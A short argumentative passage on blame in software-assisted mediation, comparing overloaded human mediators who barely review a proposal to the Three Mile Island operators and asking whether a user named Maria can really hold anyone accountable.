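The comparison with Three Mile Island is limited, because the operators were acting in an emergency on misleading readings, while a mediator can usually open the file. A mediator who has an hour for each case and chooses to skim deserves the blame, but one who has only three minutes, because the service assigns forty cases a day on top of other work, is much closer to Elish's operators.

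This weakens Maria's reason for accepting, which was that somebody would answer for the proposal. She can complain about the mediator by name, but if the service responds by dismissing a mediator who had three minutes to read her file, the replacement will use the same software and have no more time.
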